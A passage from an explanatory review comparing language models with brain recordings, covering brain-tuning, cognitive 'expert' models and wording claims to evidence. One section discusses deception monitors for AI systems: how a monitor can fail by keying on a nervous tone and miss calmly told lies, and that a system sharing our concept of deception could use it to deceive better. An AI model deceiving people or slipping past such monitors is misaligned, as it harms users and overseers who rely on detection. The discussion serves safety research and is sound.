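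She also recommends "brain-tuning", which means training a model further on brain recordings of people listening to a story or watching a film. Brain-tuned models predict the responses of new people to new stories, so they have learned more than the peculiarities of the recordings they were trained on. As with foundation models, this is evidence that researchers can make a model more brain-like, but not that the model was already brain-like.

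One weakness of the comparison with animals is that language models share no ancestor with us. Mice and people inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, so researchers have some reason to expect a finding in one to hold in the other. A language model learned from text that people wrote, which may give it similar content but is a weaker reason to expect similar mechanisms. Researchers would therefore have to check each mechanism they find in a model against human data.

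### Expert models and the value of a comparison

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more modest claim than that a model is like the brain, and tested it well. They asked whether specialising a model in one subject makes it better at predicting the brain regions associated with that subject.

The researchers made six "experts" from each of three language models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and one for reasoning. In one version they instructed the model to focus on the subject, and in the other they trained it further on relevant text. They took the matching brain regions from a database of published brain-imaging studies. The brain data came from 62 people in three fMRI datasets, two using stories and one using short passages.

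For each region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted activity inside it than outside it. They summarised the ranks of the matching experts as

$$\text{displacement} = 3.5 - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6} \text{rank}_d$$

where $\text{rank}_d$ is the position of the expert on subject d in its own region. The average rank by chance is 3.5, so a displacement of 0 means no match and 2.5 means that every expert came first in its own region. (The passage data had five regions, so chance there was 3.) With Llama 3 8B, instructions and one of the story datasets, displacement was 1.56.

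Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of three models, two methods and three datasets, and significant in 12. The combinations share people and models, so they aren't 18 independent confirmations. The researchers had also searched for good settings, such as which layer to use, and such a search can produce a positive result by itself. To allow for this, they repeated the search with the experts' labels scrambled. Average displacement was 0.31 with scrambled labels and 0.55 with the real ones. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.0002) but is only about a quarter of a rank.

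Even so, the comparison removes several problems that affect a single score. All six experts process the same text and predict the same voxels through the same kind of regression, so a low noise ceiling or a signal from word timing can't easily give the numerical expert an advantage in the numerical regions. Sourati and colleagues also made control models, for example by training on pirate English or instructing the model to be an expert on vintage typewriters, and these did not produce comparable matches.

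The result supports the claim that specialisation makes information relevant to the matching brain regions easier to read from the model, but specialisation needn't create that information. The researchers kept only the main directions of variation in each model before fitting a ridge regression, so an instruction that enlarged the number-related directions would raise the score even if the model had represented numbers all along. Sourati and colleagues suggest that text-trained models may already carry these representations. The result doesn't show that the numerical expert thinks about numbers as people do. The expert's average score across the brain also hardly changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the effect.

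### Why AI safety researchers care about shared concepts

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to want AI systems to share human concepts. A company that wants to monitor a system for deception, for example, needs to find whatever inside the system corresponds to deception as people understand it. This is an instance of ontology identification, the problem of locating the things people care about in an AI's own way of representing the world. If the system's concepts matched ours, a modest number of labelled examples might be enough to find the right signal, and the signal should then work on new cases. Engineers could also use it for steering, changing a model's activations along a chosen direction to change its behaviour.

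If the concepts don't match, the monitor could fail without anyone noticing. For example, it might have learned to detect the nervous, evasive tone of the lies in its training examples, so it could miss a lie that the system tells calmly.

Some safety researchers hope that the world divides naturally into categories that most capable minds will discover, an idea known as the natural abstractions hypothesis. If models and brains have converged on the same categories, that would support the hypothesis. But a high linear score is weak evidence that any particular concept is shared. If deception accounted for 0.5 percent of the explainable variance in the brain's responses to a set of stories, a model that ignored deception could still explain the other 99.5 percent. Paris and Finn found that a few dozen directions were enough to recover a language model's full brain score, and those directions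 may not include the concepts a monitor needs.

Another reason for doubt is that a language model's match with the brain can peak early in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews a study that tracked language models over 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The match peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through, and then levelled off or declined. It followed the models' command of the rules of language more than their ability to use language to get things done. We can learn little from such a score about concepts that a model acquires later, as with the early plateau that Shen and colleagues found.

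The same review describes more direct evidence. Researchers steered ten language models along directions the models shared with fMRI recordings of people performing tasks, and accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points. These directions evidently affect what the models do, which no encoding score can establish. But the improvement doesn't show what the directions represent, and a safety team would need to know that before using them to control behaviour.

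To support a claim about deception, researchers could identify the signal using one set of cases and test it on others where the usual signs of deception are misleading, such as lies told calmly and truths told nervously. They could then change the signal and check whether the model's other judgments change as a person's would. For instance, if the change makes the model judge a seller to be deceptive, it should also make the model rate the seller's next statement as less trustworthy. These tests don't require brain scans, because people can say which cases they consider deceptive.

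The search also needs controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining AI models, even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. If the same procedure finds an equally convincing "deception signal" in an untrained copy of the model, the original finding is weak evidence that the trained model represents deception.

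Even a proven match between human and AI concepts would solve only part of the safety problem. A system with exactly our concept of deception could use it to avoid deceiving people or to deceive them more effectively.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Strong claims often come from leaving out the conditions of a result. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* states that the strongest transformers explain close to 100 percent of the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. That holds for only two of the three datasets Schrimpf and colleagues used, and only against a ceiling that was probably too low. The table gives more careful wording for several common claims.

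| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the brain almost perfectly | Held-out passages, a sound noise ceiling and baselines for timing and position | On these stimuli, this layer reached a stated share of the estimated ceiling |
| The model and the brain have the same geometry | A good match with a mapping limited to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Weighted sums of the model's features predict brain activity |
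| The model has human object concepts | Fine distinctions within categories, tests of inference and evidence of causal use | The model's judgments of which everyday objects are alike resemble people's |
| Language models are mechanistic models of human language | Working rivals that do worse, and matching interventions in models and people | Language models show one way in which a system can learn language |
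| Specialised models work like specialised brain regions | Interventions on the specialised features and on the regions | Specialised models predict the matching regions somewhat better than other specialised models do |
| AI models become brain-like on their own | Models with no brain data in their training, and tests that dissimilar models fail | Training on ordinary images or text improves brain prediction in many models |
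| We can steer an AI by human concepts | New cases that separate the concept from its usual signs, with control interventions | Changing this signal had these effects on these tasks |

Claims that AI is unlike the brain need the same care. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an fMRI study which suggests that language models organise meaning differently from people when it depends on word order. GPT-4's ratings in the experiment by Fodor and colleagues show that it can tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so the finding should not be read as a claim that language models can't make this distinction.
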